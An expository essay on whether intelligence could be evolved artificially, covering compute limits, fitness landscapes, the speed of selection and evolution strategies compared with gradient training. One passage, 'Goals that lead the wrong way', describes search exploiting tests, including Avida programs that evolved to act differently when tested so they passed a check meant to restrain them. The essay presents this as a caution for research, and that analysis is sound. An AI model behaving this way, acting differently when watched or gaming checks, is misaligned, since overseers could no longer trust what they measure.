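The energy supply limits how much computation additional data centres could provide. At the H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules. The world's total energy use is roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is more than 100 million years of supply. Finishing within one year would take over ten thousand times the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

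Ho and colleagues estimate how much more efficient ordinary silicon chips could become. These chips lose energy mainly when they switch transistors and charge the wires between them. For each operation at 4-bit precision, they assume between 30 and 3,000 switches, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. They estimate the wiring loss from the wires' length, capacitance and voltage. Sampling many combinations of these values gives a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. Energy per operation grows roughly with the square of the precision, so the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

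At the 16-bit limit, 10^41 FLOP would still require as much energy as the world now uses in over half a million years. At 4 bits, if neurons can be modelled that crudely, it would require about 35,000 years' worth. Even in the 4-bit case, the electricity alone would cost about 6 × 10^17 dollars at the ten cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues use, thousands of times the world's annual economic output. Their limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy instead of losing it as heat, but they regard it as a change of paradigm.

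The table shows how long one gigawatt data centre would take for several of the totals above.

| Total | FLOP | Years with H100 chips | Years with chips at the 4-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's worms, each with its own detailed surroundings | 10^48 | 2 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 7 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^12 | 700 million |
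| The anchor with 5 orders of magnitude saved | 10^36 | 20 million | 7,000 |
| The anchor with 10 orders of magnitude saved | 10^31 | 230 | less than a month |

Neither present chips nor the best silicon chips that Ho and colleagues think possible could replay evolution directly. If the computation needed were reduced by five orders of magnitude, the ideal chips would use about four months of the world's energy, which is extremely expensive but physically conceivable. If it were reduced by ten, two dozen of today's largest data centres could finish in ten years. Any correction for luck would raise the requirement again, and even the hard-steps estimates of two to seven orders of magnitude would undo much of the saving.

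So the computational premise depends almost entirely on how much computation can be saved by directing the search. Shulman and Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2012, when they thought the argument might have to overcome a shortfall in computing power of as many as thirty orders of magnitude. Hardware improvements have since made up about five of those.

### Generations run one after another

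Elapsed time is a separate limit that more hardware can't remove. Shulman and Bostrom's one-year run would have to simulate each second of an animal's life in a billionth of a second. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, so it would complete fewer than two cycles for each simulated second.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts the maximum firing rate of a typical neuron at about 200 spikes a second. If a simulation needs 200 sequential steps for each second of life and completes each step in one clock cycle, simulating a billion years would take about 110 years, and simulating Cotra's 600 million years would take about 65. These times are underestimates, because any real model needs many cycles per step and signals take time to travel. Even light covers only 16 centimetres in one cycle. A faithful replay of evolution would therefore take longer than a human timescale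 on chips of this speed, no matter how many were used.

An evolutionary search can judge candidates in much less time than a natural lifetime. At one second per generation, it could run about 3 × 10^7 generations in a year. Whether that is enough depends on how many generations the search needs. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) gives natural generation times ranging from minutes for bacteria to about 20 years for humans. If our ancestors since the first neurons averaged one generation a year, a search would take about 20 years to run the same number of generations at one second each. If they averaged ten a year, it would take about 190 years.

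The later part of the history is much shorter, with only 300,000 generations of 20 years in the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees. At one second each, these would take three and a half days, but one second is hardly enough to simulate a child's upbringing. At the generous speed assumed above, a 20-year upbringing takes a little over a minute and the 300,000 generations take about eight months. A search that could start from something like an ape's brain would have more than enough time, but nobody has such a starting point.

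Using robots would be far less practical than using simulations. Letting evolved minds learn in physical bodies would avoid the computation needed to simulate a world, but Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating important evolutionary developments in real time might take millions of years.

### The evolution anchor as a forecast

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecast when the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, which she defined as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, would become affordable. She was not proposing to evolve an AI. She estimated the training computation in six ways, of which the evolution anchor requires the most computation, and gave that anchor a weight of 10%. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her estimate spanned about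 22 orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her forecast was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejects this method of forecasting AI. He argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about minds and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the last. He is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one that uses less computation than a brain, because neurons are slow and far from the physical limits of efficiency. He recalls that in 2006 he dismissed an estimate based on evolution as ridiculously large. He thought it appealed to people because it let them forecast AI without any idea of how to design a mind.

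A colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy replied that the report sets a soft upper limit and doesn't predict which method will succeed. The colleague argued that by the time a method needing a lot of computation becomes affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or one that needs less. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the more demanding method works at all. He thought large neural networks probably wouldn't work, while the colleague thought they probably would.

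Evolution has produced intelligence once, which is strong evidence that evolutionary search can work. But the computation it used is an upper limit on what people would need only if they can also supply the right environment and encoding, and if Earth wasn't unusually lucky. The limit also doesn't help much in predicting when advanced AI could arrive, because it applies to time only if someone can run the search, and silicon chips are unlikely to deliver 10^41 FLOP.

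By 2026, Cotra's overall forecast had proved too slow, at least in its inputs. Effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grew about 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy gains, and expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency actually tripled each year. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to about 2030.

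Astral Codex Ten gives each side partial credit. Progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s. The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast, since keeping only the anchor for a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the model's dates. The systems that progressed faster than forecast came from gradient training, which needs much less computation than evolution to improve a neural network, so their progress is no evidence that anybody could obtain enough computation to evolve one.

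## How fast selection works with and without a graded goal

Nobody can obtain enough computation to replay evolution, so the optimistic case depends on how much a chosen goal can reduce the computation needed. The reduction may be enormous or zero, depending mainly on whether the score rises with partial progress. Biologists and computer scientists picture this as a fitness landscape, a map on which each point is a candidate, neighbouring points differ by one change, and height is the score. Evolutionary search works well where a slope leads up to the target and badly where the ground around the target is flat.

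### Credit for partial answers

Suppose the target is a string of 100 ones. The simplest evolutionary search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single string. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

If the score is the number of ones, a trial can improve the string by flipping one wrong bit and leaving the other 99 bits unchanged. The chance of this is 1/100 × 0.99^99, or about 1 in 270, for each wrong bit. An improvement therefore takes about five trials when fifty bits are wrong and about 270 when only one is. Adding up the waits gives roughly *e n* ln *n* trials, where *n* is the length of the string and *e* is about 2.718, or about 1,250 trials for 100 bits.

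In 2002, Droste, Jansen and Wegener published the first theoretical analysis of this algorithm's running time on linear functions, where each bit adds its own fixed amount to the score. According to Jägersküpper's *A Mix of Markov-Chain and Drift Analysis*, their long, complicated proof showed that the expected time grows no faster than a constant times *n* log *n*. Witt's *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of a Randomized Search Heuristic* (2013) reduced the bound to *e n* ln *n* plus a term proportional to *n*. That term could amount to a few hundred trials at this length, so 1,250 is only approximate.

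Now suppose the complete string scores one and every other string scores zero. Computer scientists call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Every copy scores zero until one happens to match the complete string, so the search wanders at random. It needs on the order of 2^100 trials, or about 10^30.

A cleverer algorithm would hardly help. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* describes Droste and colleagues' model of algorithms that can learn about a problem only from the scores of the candidates they try. When the problem is a needle in a haystack, a failed guess rules out only that string, so even a search that never repeats a guess must try about half of all the strings on average.

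At a billion trials a second, the search would take about a microsecond with partial credit and about 40 trillion years without it. On a computer a million times faster, the search without partial credit would still take 40 million years.

Partial credit doesn't have to be as fine as one bit at a time. Suppose the score rises only when a whole block of bits is correct, and the search guesses one block at random until the score rises, then moves on to the next:

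| Block that earns credit | Average number of guesses for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 200 |
| 10 bits | 10,000 |
| 20 bits | 5 million |
| 50 bits | 2 × 10^15 |
| 100 bits | 10^30 |

Search time depends mostly on the largest group of changes that bring no benefit until all of them are in place. A search for a 100-bit string could find the first 50 bits in about a hundred guesses if each correct bit is rewarded, but it would still need about 10^15 guesses for the other 50 if they are rewarded only when all are correct. Likewise, for the evolution of intelligence, the size of the largest group of changes that help only in combination matters more than the total number of changes separating a worm's brain from a human one.

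Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, thought the size of the target relative to the space was not enough to measure the power of a search, as he explained in an online discussion. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure.

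### Landscapes that defeat hill-climbing

A score can also make the search slower than random guessing. Suppose 100 ones is still the best string, but every other string scores one point for each zero. The (1+1) algorithm then climbs quickly to a string of 100 zeros. To get from there to the target, it would have to flip every bit in the same trial, which has a probability of 1 in 10^200. Random guessing would succeed about once in 10^30 tries.

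The string of zeros is a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) argues that on some fitness landscapes, natural selection would need an infeasible number of steps to reach even a local optimum, although biologists traditionally assumed it could do so quickly. A step uphill may always be available, but the path is too long and winding to complete. Such landscapes exist even without reciprocal sign epistasis, the kind of interaction between mutations that produces separate local optima.

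In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues asked how the time needed to find a useful genetic sequence grows with the sequence's length. They found that on many landscapes it grows exponentially, so each additional letter multiplies the time. This holds even when the target is surrounded by broad slopes, or when many targets are scattered through the space. A broad slope can still cover a vanishingly small fraction of all sequences, and a search that starts outside it has to find it first.

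They also found a process that avoids this problem, which they call regeneration. If something keeps producing new starting sequences a few changes away from the target, the search time grows only as a power of the sequence length, which is much slower growth. Gene duplication may do this in nature. If harmful mutations ruin a spare copy of a working gene, the organism can make another copy, so the search restarts each time from a sequence that nearly works.

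This helps engineers who already have a system close to the target more than anyone hoping to evolve intelligence from nothing, because the engineers can restart the search from that system as often as they like. Anyone without such a system needs a fitness measure that rewards small improvements from their starting point all the way to the target.

### What one generation can add

Even when each small step is an improvement, a species can change only as fast as some of its members die or fail to breed while others succeed. In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, calculated that replacing one version of a gene with a better one typically takes about 30 times as many deaths as the population has members, spread over many generations. If a tenth of each generation dies for this reason, a replacement takes 300 generations. At that rate, the 300,000 generations since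 our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would allow only about 1,000 replacements.

Motoo Kimura converted this cost into information in 1961. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names him among the first to treat natural selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. One bit halves the number of possibilities. A gene variant that spreads from one copy in 1,024 to the whole population has doubled its share ten times, so selection has accumulated ten bits. Kimura estimated that the line leading to humans had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period.

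The main result of Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restated in his 2022 postscript of the same name, is a similarly strict limit. The genetic information expressed in any part of an organism can't grow faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on that part, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) tried to use this reasoning to set a limit on the whole human genome. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which amounts to three bits. Yudkowsky estimated the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool. Beneficial mutations therefore have to share a small amount of selection, most of which goes to removing harmful ones.

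Yudkowsky's second premise was a principle known as "one mutation, one death". A severely harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. In a stable population, each harmful mutation therefore eventually causes one death. Copying errors in mammals affect about one DNA letter in 10^8 per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could keep at most about 10^8 of the genome's three billion letters in working order, which is 25 megabytes at two bits a letter.

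Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his calculation, and the results did not match. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 10^-8, that would allow 10^16 letters, far more than the genome contains. Yudkowsky added a notice to the post asking people not to cite his calculation.

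According to the LessWrong wiki, the mistake is to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Removing a mutation may require a death, but the same death can remove many others. If individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average and mate at random, those in the worse half of the population carry about the square root of *N* more than those in the better half. Removing the worse half therefore eliminates far more than one mutation per death. Haldane's calculation is open to the same objection, because it assumes that each gene replacement requires its own separate deaths.

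In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay had already worked out the corresponding result for beneficial changes. In his model, as in the 100-bit example, fitness is the number of good bits in the genome. A population gains about one bit per generation without recombination, and on the order of the square root of the genome's size with it.

In a random population of 10,000-bit strings, individuals have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Breeding only from the better half raises the average by about 40 bits in one generation. If the survivors only copy themselves, the population soon consists of near-identical descendants of a few strings, and further gains depend on new mutations. If they recombine, each generation mixes good bits from different parents and restores most of the spread, so selection can keep gaining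 tens of bits at a time. Under MacKay's assumptions, the population gets from 5,000 good bits to nearly 10,000 in about 200 generations, compared with about 5,000 generations at one bit per generation.

MacKay's result depends on each bit adding the same amount to fitness, independently of the others. It also requires a population large enough that each good bit is present in at least one member. Recombination can't speed up the search for an arrangement that is useless until all its parts are present, and may slow it down by breaking up partly assembled combinations.

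The most general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by comparing what evolution produces under selection with what it would produce by chance. If selection fixes a particular letter at each of *n* places in the genome, it has accumulated 2*n* bits, since each place could have held any of four letters. The measure also covers the more common case, in which selection only makes some letters more likely than others.

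Hledík and colleagues prove that the information gained in one generation can't exceed *k* × *N* × *C*. Here *N* is the size of the population and *C* is the average cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents. A population of 10,000 with an average cost of 0.1 bits can gain at most 1,000 bits per generation in the first case and 2,000 in the second, though a real population may gain far less. They also found that selection accumulates the most information relative to *C* when it acts weakly on many genes at once, as seems to be the case for many traits.

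There is no general law that evolution gains at most one bit per generation. Observations of nature support slow progress more strongly than the proofs do. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and that there is no reason to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur was.

The bits also measure how much selection contributed, not how complex the finished organism is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. If a stretch of DNA is copied many times and the copies then change, little selection may have been needed to make many letters useful. Yudkowsky agreed that a duplicated gene can give an organism two working proteins sooner than counting letters would suggest.

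A programmer can avoid some of the biological limits. A computer can make a million offspring from one parent and keep only the best, a rate of loss no mammal species could survive. But by Yudkowsky's count, keeping one in a million gives about 20 bits, less than seven times the three bits from a family of 16, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates to test. Recombination increases speed with less testing, provided the problem can be divided into parts that are useful separately.

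If selection gained about one bit of information per generation, it accumulated only about 37 kilobytes in the 300,000 generations since the chimpanzee split. The difference between an ape's brain and ours would then take surprisingly little space to write down, but that wouldn't make it easy to find, because selection obtained each bit by testing whole populations of animals over their lifetimes.

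### An experiment with digital organisms

Richard Lenski and colleagues directly tested the value of partial credit in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for running time. A program that performed a logical operation on its input numbers got extra running time, which let it make more copies.

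The most complicated operation compared two numbers bit by bit and reported where they were equal. No single instruction did this, so the programs had to combine many simpler instructions in the right order. In one set of populations, Lenski and colleagues also rewarded several simpler operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. In a control set, they rewarded only the most complicated operation.

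Many populations in the first set evolved the complex operation, but none in the second did. The first programs to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but many earlier mutations were also essential. Most of these had spread because they helped with simpler operations. No single simpler operation was essential, and different populations took different routes. In some cases, a mutation that was initially harmful later turned out to be necessary.

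This is good evidence that evolutionary search can build a complex ability when simpler, useful abilities lead up to it. It is weaker evidence about intelligence. Logical operations have a known structure, and Lenski and colleagues could choose rewards that were likely to supply useful parts, but nobody has a comparable list of rewards for general intelligence. However, the populations reached the complex ability by several routes, which suggests that the list doesn't have to be perfect if it contains enough alternatives.

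### How learning can supply a slope

Partial credit can also come from the candidates' ability to learn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a very small model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism has 20 genes, and each gene sets one connection in its brain. Only one combination of the 20 settings is useful, and getting 19 right is no better than getting none right.

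There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Without learning, a population of 1,000 random organisms would contain the right one about once in a thousand generations. Even then it would probably be lost, because mating with an organism that lacks the combination would break it up.

Hinton and Nowlan let some of the genes leave their connections undecided. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being undecided. Every organism then had 1,000 learning trials, and in each one it set its undecided connections at random. If an organism found the right combination, it kept that combination and stopped searching. The more trials it had left, the more offspring it could expect, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never succeeded.

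An organism with one wrong gene can never succeed. The chance of having no wrong genes is 0.75^20, so about three organisms in the first thousand are capable of learning the answer, and usually at least one does so within the first few generations. Its descendants then compete on how quickly they learn. A random guess is right once in 1,024 trials with ten undecided connections and once in 512 with nine, so each correct gene that replaces an undecided one halves the typical search.

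| Undecided connections, with all other genes right | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 |
| 8 | about 15 |
| 5 | about 19 |
| 0 | 20 |

Learning turned an all-or-nothing goal into a graded one. In the simulation, wrong genes almost disappeared within a few dozen generations, and correct ones became much more common. Selection favoured organisms that were born closer to the answer. What they learned was never written into their genes, whereas under Lamarck's theory of inheritance it would have been. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in the 1890s.

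The table also shows why the slope flattens near the top. An organism with five undecided connections needs only about 32 of its 1,000 trials to find the answer, so fixing another gene gains it very little. This is why many connections stayed undecided in the simulation.

Learning reduces the number of generations needed here far more than the number of trials. A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each can use up to a million trials in one generation, about as many as it would take to try every combination once. Animals still benefit, because trying another behaviour takes far less time and energy than raising another animal. On a computer, the advantage depends on how much less computation it takes to continue testing one candidate than to create a new one. The model also assumes that organisms recognise the answer when they find it. A search for intelligence would need learners that can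 tell when they have improved, which moves part of the problem from the fitness function to the learning rule.

### Goals that lead the wrong way

The examples so far suggest that a good score makes evolutionary search enormously faster. But a score that seems sensible can also steer the search into a dead end, as in the earlier example of a robot scored on its distance from an exit. If a wall blocks the direct route, the robots stuck behind it score best, and any change that moves them back towards the open route lowers their score.

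In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed evolving maze-solving robots without scoring them on how close they get to the exit. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up somewhere different from where previous robots ended up. Once robots have reached every dead end, another robot can do well only by going somewhere new. In a maze with misleading corridors, novelty search found the exit in almost every run, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit usually failed.

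This complicates the claim that evolution was slow because it had no goal. Natural evolution keeps traits that help in any of a vast number of ways of life, and some of these ways of life may have produced parts that a search for intelligence alone would have discarded. Feathers, for example, appeared on dinosaurs that couldn't fly, so someone selecting dinosaurs for flight would have had no reason to keep the first feathers.

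But the maze made novelty search much easier. Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for ending in new positions, and a walled maze has only so many. When they opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search mostly failed too. The range of possible behaviors is vastly larger for a mind, and most new ones would be pointless. Someone still has to decide which differences count, which requires some idea of what leads to intelligence.

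Another danger is that the search finds candidates that score well without doing the task. Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected cases from across the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, researchers used evolutionary search to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. A candidate passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

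A case from Avida is more troubling. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to prevent mutations from making programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs in the main population soon sped up anyway. They had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test inputs, so they passed the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment. Programs evolved that used the faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed.

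Selection kept whatever passed the test, so the programs could exploit its flaws without any intent to deceive. A stronger search will find more such loopholes. Researchers usually notice when a program outputs an empty list, but a flaw in a test of general intelligence might be much harder to notice, especially if nobody can examine each of millions of candidates.

### Can anyone write a graded test of intelligence?

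Legg argued in 2008 that artificial evolution could be much faster than natural evolution if people could define and measure intelligence in a general enough way, because a search could then reward it directly. Legg also proposed supplying a virtual body instead of evolving one, and starting with a simple intelligence in a simple environment before making both more complex.

He had a candidate for the measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of human intelligence that experts had given, extracted the features they considered essential and put them into mathematical form. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any computable process that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is a sum over all such environments:

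score = sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Every agent, however stupid, gets a number, and doing a little better in any environment raises it slightly.

This addresses the common objection that people can't agree on what intelligence is well enough to score it. Selection can work without that agreement, as long as the score favours the right candidates. The measure is also hard to satisfy with a single trick, because it covers every environment a computer could simulate.

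Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out *K* in every case. Legg and Joel Veness later built a prototype that estimates the score by running agents in environments generated from random short programs. Sampling makes the test usable but noisy. Evolutionary search depends on small improvements, and detecting an improvement of one part in a thousand may take on the order of a million samples, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

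The weights are also a problem, because an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much. A candidate can therefore gain more by getting slightly better at guessing simple patterns than by beginning to plan in a complicated world. An experimenter could change the weights, but would then have to judge which environments call for general intelligence, and the measure was supposed to replace that judgement.

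An archived message from an online discussion, *Re: Genius dogs*, puts the case against more simply. It imagines an ordinary person using an extremely fast computer to evolve an intelligent neural network. Given a fitness function, the rest is easy, and in principle even an exhaustive search would do. But the computer has to apply the function automatically, because a person would take too long to judge every network. The message rejects an existing IQ test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. People who do well on such a test tend to be good at other things too, but a network that evolved to complete the patterns might be able to do nothing else.

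Varied tests, with new questions for each generation, would make narrow tricks less useful and would probably stop a search from memorising answers. They don't ensure that a series of small improvements can lead to better candidates, which is the harder requirement. That depends on how the programmer encodes candidates as well as on how the test scores them. The same test can allow gradual improvement with one encoding but leave the search little better than random guessing with another.

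The range of animal minds gives some reason for optimism. Worms, fish, crows and apes all survive with the brains they have, so at least one route to human intelligence passed through many useful intermediate stages, though some of the steps between stages may have been very lucky.

A programmer could still try to write a series of gradually harder tests and see how far a search gets. At each stage, some small change to a candidate that passed the last test would have to earn at least a little credit on the next. If the scores stopped rising, the programmer would have trouble telling whether the tests had a gap, the encoding contained no better design, or the search merely needed another million generations, because the scores would look the same in all three cases.

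## Random mutation compared with gradient training

Even on a smooth slope, a search that makes random changes has to test many of them to find which way is up. The developers of today's AI systems avoid most of this testing by calculating the direction. A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Training adjusts some of these numbers, called parameters or weights. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the score would change if that parameter rose slightly. In gradient training, a computer calculates this list, moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. This is an extreme form of informed variation, although nobody has to understand what any single parameter does.

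### The cost of finding a direction

A computer scores a network on one example by running a forward pass, which uses each parameter in about one multiplication. Backpropagation then works backwards from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it, which takes about two more multiplications per parameter. A complete gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many parameters there are.

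One alternative to backpropagation is to change each parameter slightly, one at a time, and see whether the score improves. With a billion parameters, a single step takes a billion forward passes. If each pass takes a hundredth of a second, the step takes nearly four months, compared with 0.03 seconds for backpropagation.

An evolution strategy adds random numbers to all of a network's parameters at once, scores the altered network, repeats this with other random numbers, and moves the original network towards the changes that scored well. On average this movement follows the gradient, but any one estimate of the gradient is very noisy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error in the estimate, assuming that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the parameters and that the search tests each random direction both forwards and backwards. With *d* parameters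 and *N* random directions, the squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the true gradient.

They also made such estimates for 256-parameter pieces of a small language model. With 8,192 random directions, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true gradient (1 means the two point the same way), as the formula predicts for 32 directions per parameter. At the same rate, a billion parameters would need 32 billion directions, or 64 billion forward passes. Backpropagation gives a slightly more accurate gradient with the compute of three forward passes.

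A search can also take many small steps from much poorer estimates of the gradient and let the errors partly cancel. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analysed this approach for convex functions, which have no false optima to get stuck in. They found that random search usually needs at most *n* times as many steps as a gradient method, where *n* is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the worst case is a billion times as many steps. Testing the directions on separate machines would save time but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

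A genetic algorithm gets less information from each trial than gradient training does, because it uses the scores only to decide which candidates to copy. Selecting the best of a million candidates provides about 20 bits of information, while a gradient provides a number for every parameter.

Gradients give no direction when only the complete answer earns any credit, because they are then zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation also needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, while an evolution strategy can use any score that a computer can calculate.

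### When few directions matter

The penalty is a billion if every parameter affects the score independently. Suppose instead that the score depends on only 1,000 combinations of the billion parameters. A random change to all the parameters also changes those 1,000 combinations at random, and its other effects don't change the score. The noise that affects the score is then the same as in a network with 1,000 parameters, so 32,000 directions give the accuracy that otherwise takes 32 billion, even if the combinations that matter are unknown.

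There is evidence that large language models are like this after pretraining, when developers use gradients to train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer adjusted a pretrained model along only 200 randomly chosen directions. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this achieved 90% of the performance of adjusting every parameter.

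That result applies to models already trained with gradients. An untrained network has to learn grammar, facts and everything else, so many more directions probably matter. The evidence an experiment gives about evolution therefore depends heavily on whether it started from random weights.

### Networks evolved from random weights

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty could be small even without pretraining. They started with random weights and evolved networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. They taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes using 1,440 processor cores. On Atari, an hour of evolution on 720 cores took about as much computation as a day of training with a standard gradient method. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed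 three to ten times as much game data, but less computation for each frame.

The networks compared had at most a few million parameters. The comparison also favoured evolution because the gradient method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. A program playing a game may make thousands of moves before the score shows whether they were good, so these gradients are themselves noisy estimates. When every training example comes with the right answer, the gradient is far more accurate and random search loses by more.

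In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber tried an even simpler method, a genetic algorithm without recombination. It started with 1,000 random networks of about four million parameters, kept the best 20, and filled the next generation with randomly altered copies. It was competitive with evolution strategies and standard gradient methods on Atari. On a few of the games, the best of many random networks beat a gradient-trained one, so those games required less learning than people had assumed.

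In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolution to change a network's design, for example by adding a layer, and gradient training to set its weights. The search started from very simple designs with a population of about 1,000, and reached 94.6% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. An altered network kept its parent's trained weights wherever they still fitted, so it inherited what its parent had learned, which animals can't do genetically. In a 2019 follow-up, Real and colleagues tested 20,000 designs on 450 graphics chips over about a week. The best was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed networks, although people had designed its building blocks.

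Real and colleagues removed most of that help in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They evolved the learning method itself, starting from empty programs and mutating them with about 65 basic mathematical operations. Even for simple tasks, an accurate program could be as rare as one in 10^12. The search still found small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, and later several refinements that researchers already knew. An evolved program slightly outperformed a comparable hand-designed network on small, simplified images. Evolution can therefore discover gradient learning from basic mathematical operations, at least when the tasks are small enough that enormous numbers of programs can be tested.

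### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried random changes on pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using only 30 random variants per step. Researchers had long assumed that such changes were hopeless for models with billions of parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

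Evolution beat two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods on all seven models. It raised the accuracy of one model with 7 billion parameters from 31% to 67%, compared with about 55% for the better gradient-based method. Averaged over the models, evolution added 36 percentage points and reinforcement learning added 18 to 21. In most cases, evolution reached the same accuracy with less than a fifth as many scored examples.

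With 30 random directions and billions of parameters, each estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method still works because few directions matter in a pretrained model, but they did not test this. They also suggest that averaging over random variants smooths out a jagged score, which would help most when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

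The same averaging may have made the score harder to exploit. When the researchers rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols, and evolution did not. Evolution rewards a whole neighbourhood of weight settings, so a flaw that only one precise setting can exploit adds little to the score. But this result comes from one kind of reward in one model, and selection can also exploit loopholes, as it did when digital organisms evolved to pass Ofria's test.

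Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces the computation needed to test variants. A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has nearly 17 million weights, and the usual method generates a random change for each one. EGGROLL generates two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other to get all the changes. The variants can then share most of their arithmetic, which made training about 100 times faster for models with billions of parameters. The sum of many such changes can still move the weights in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the squared error for a layer of this size.

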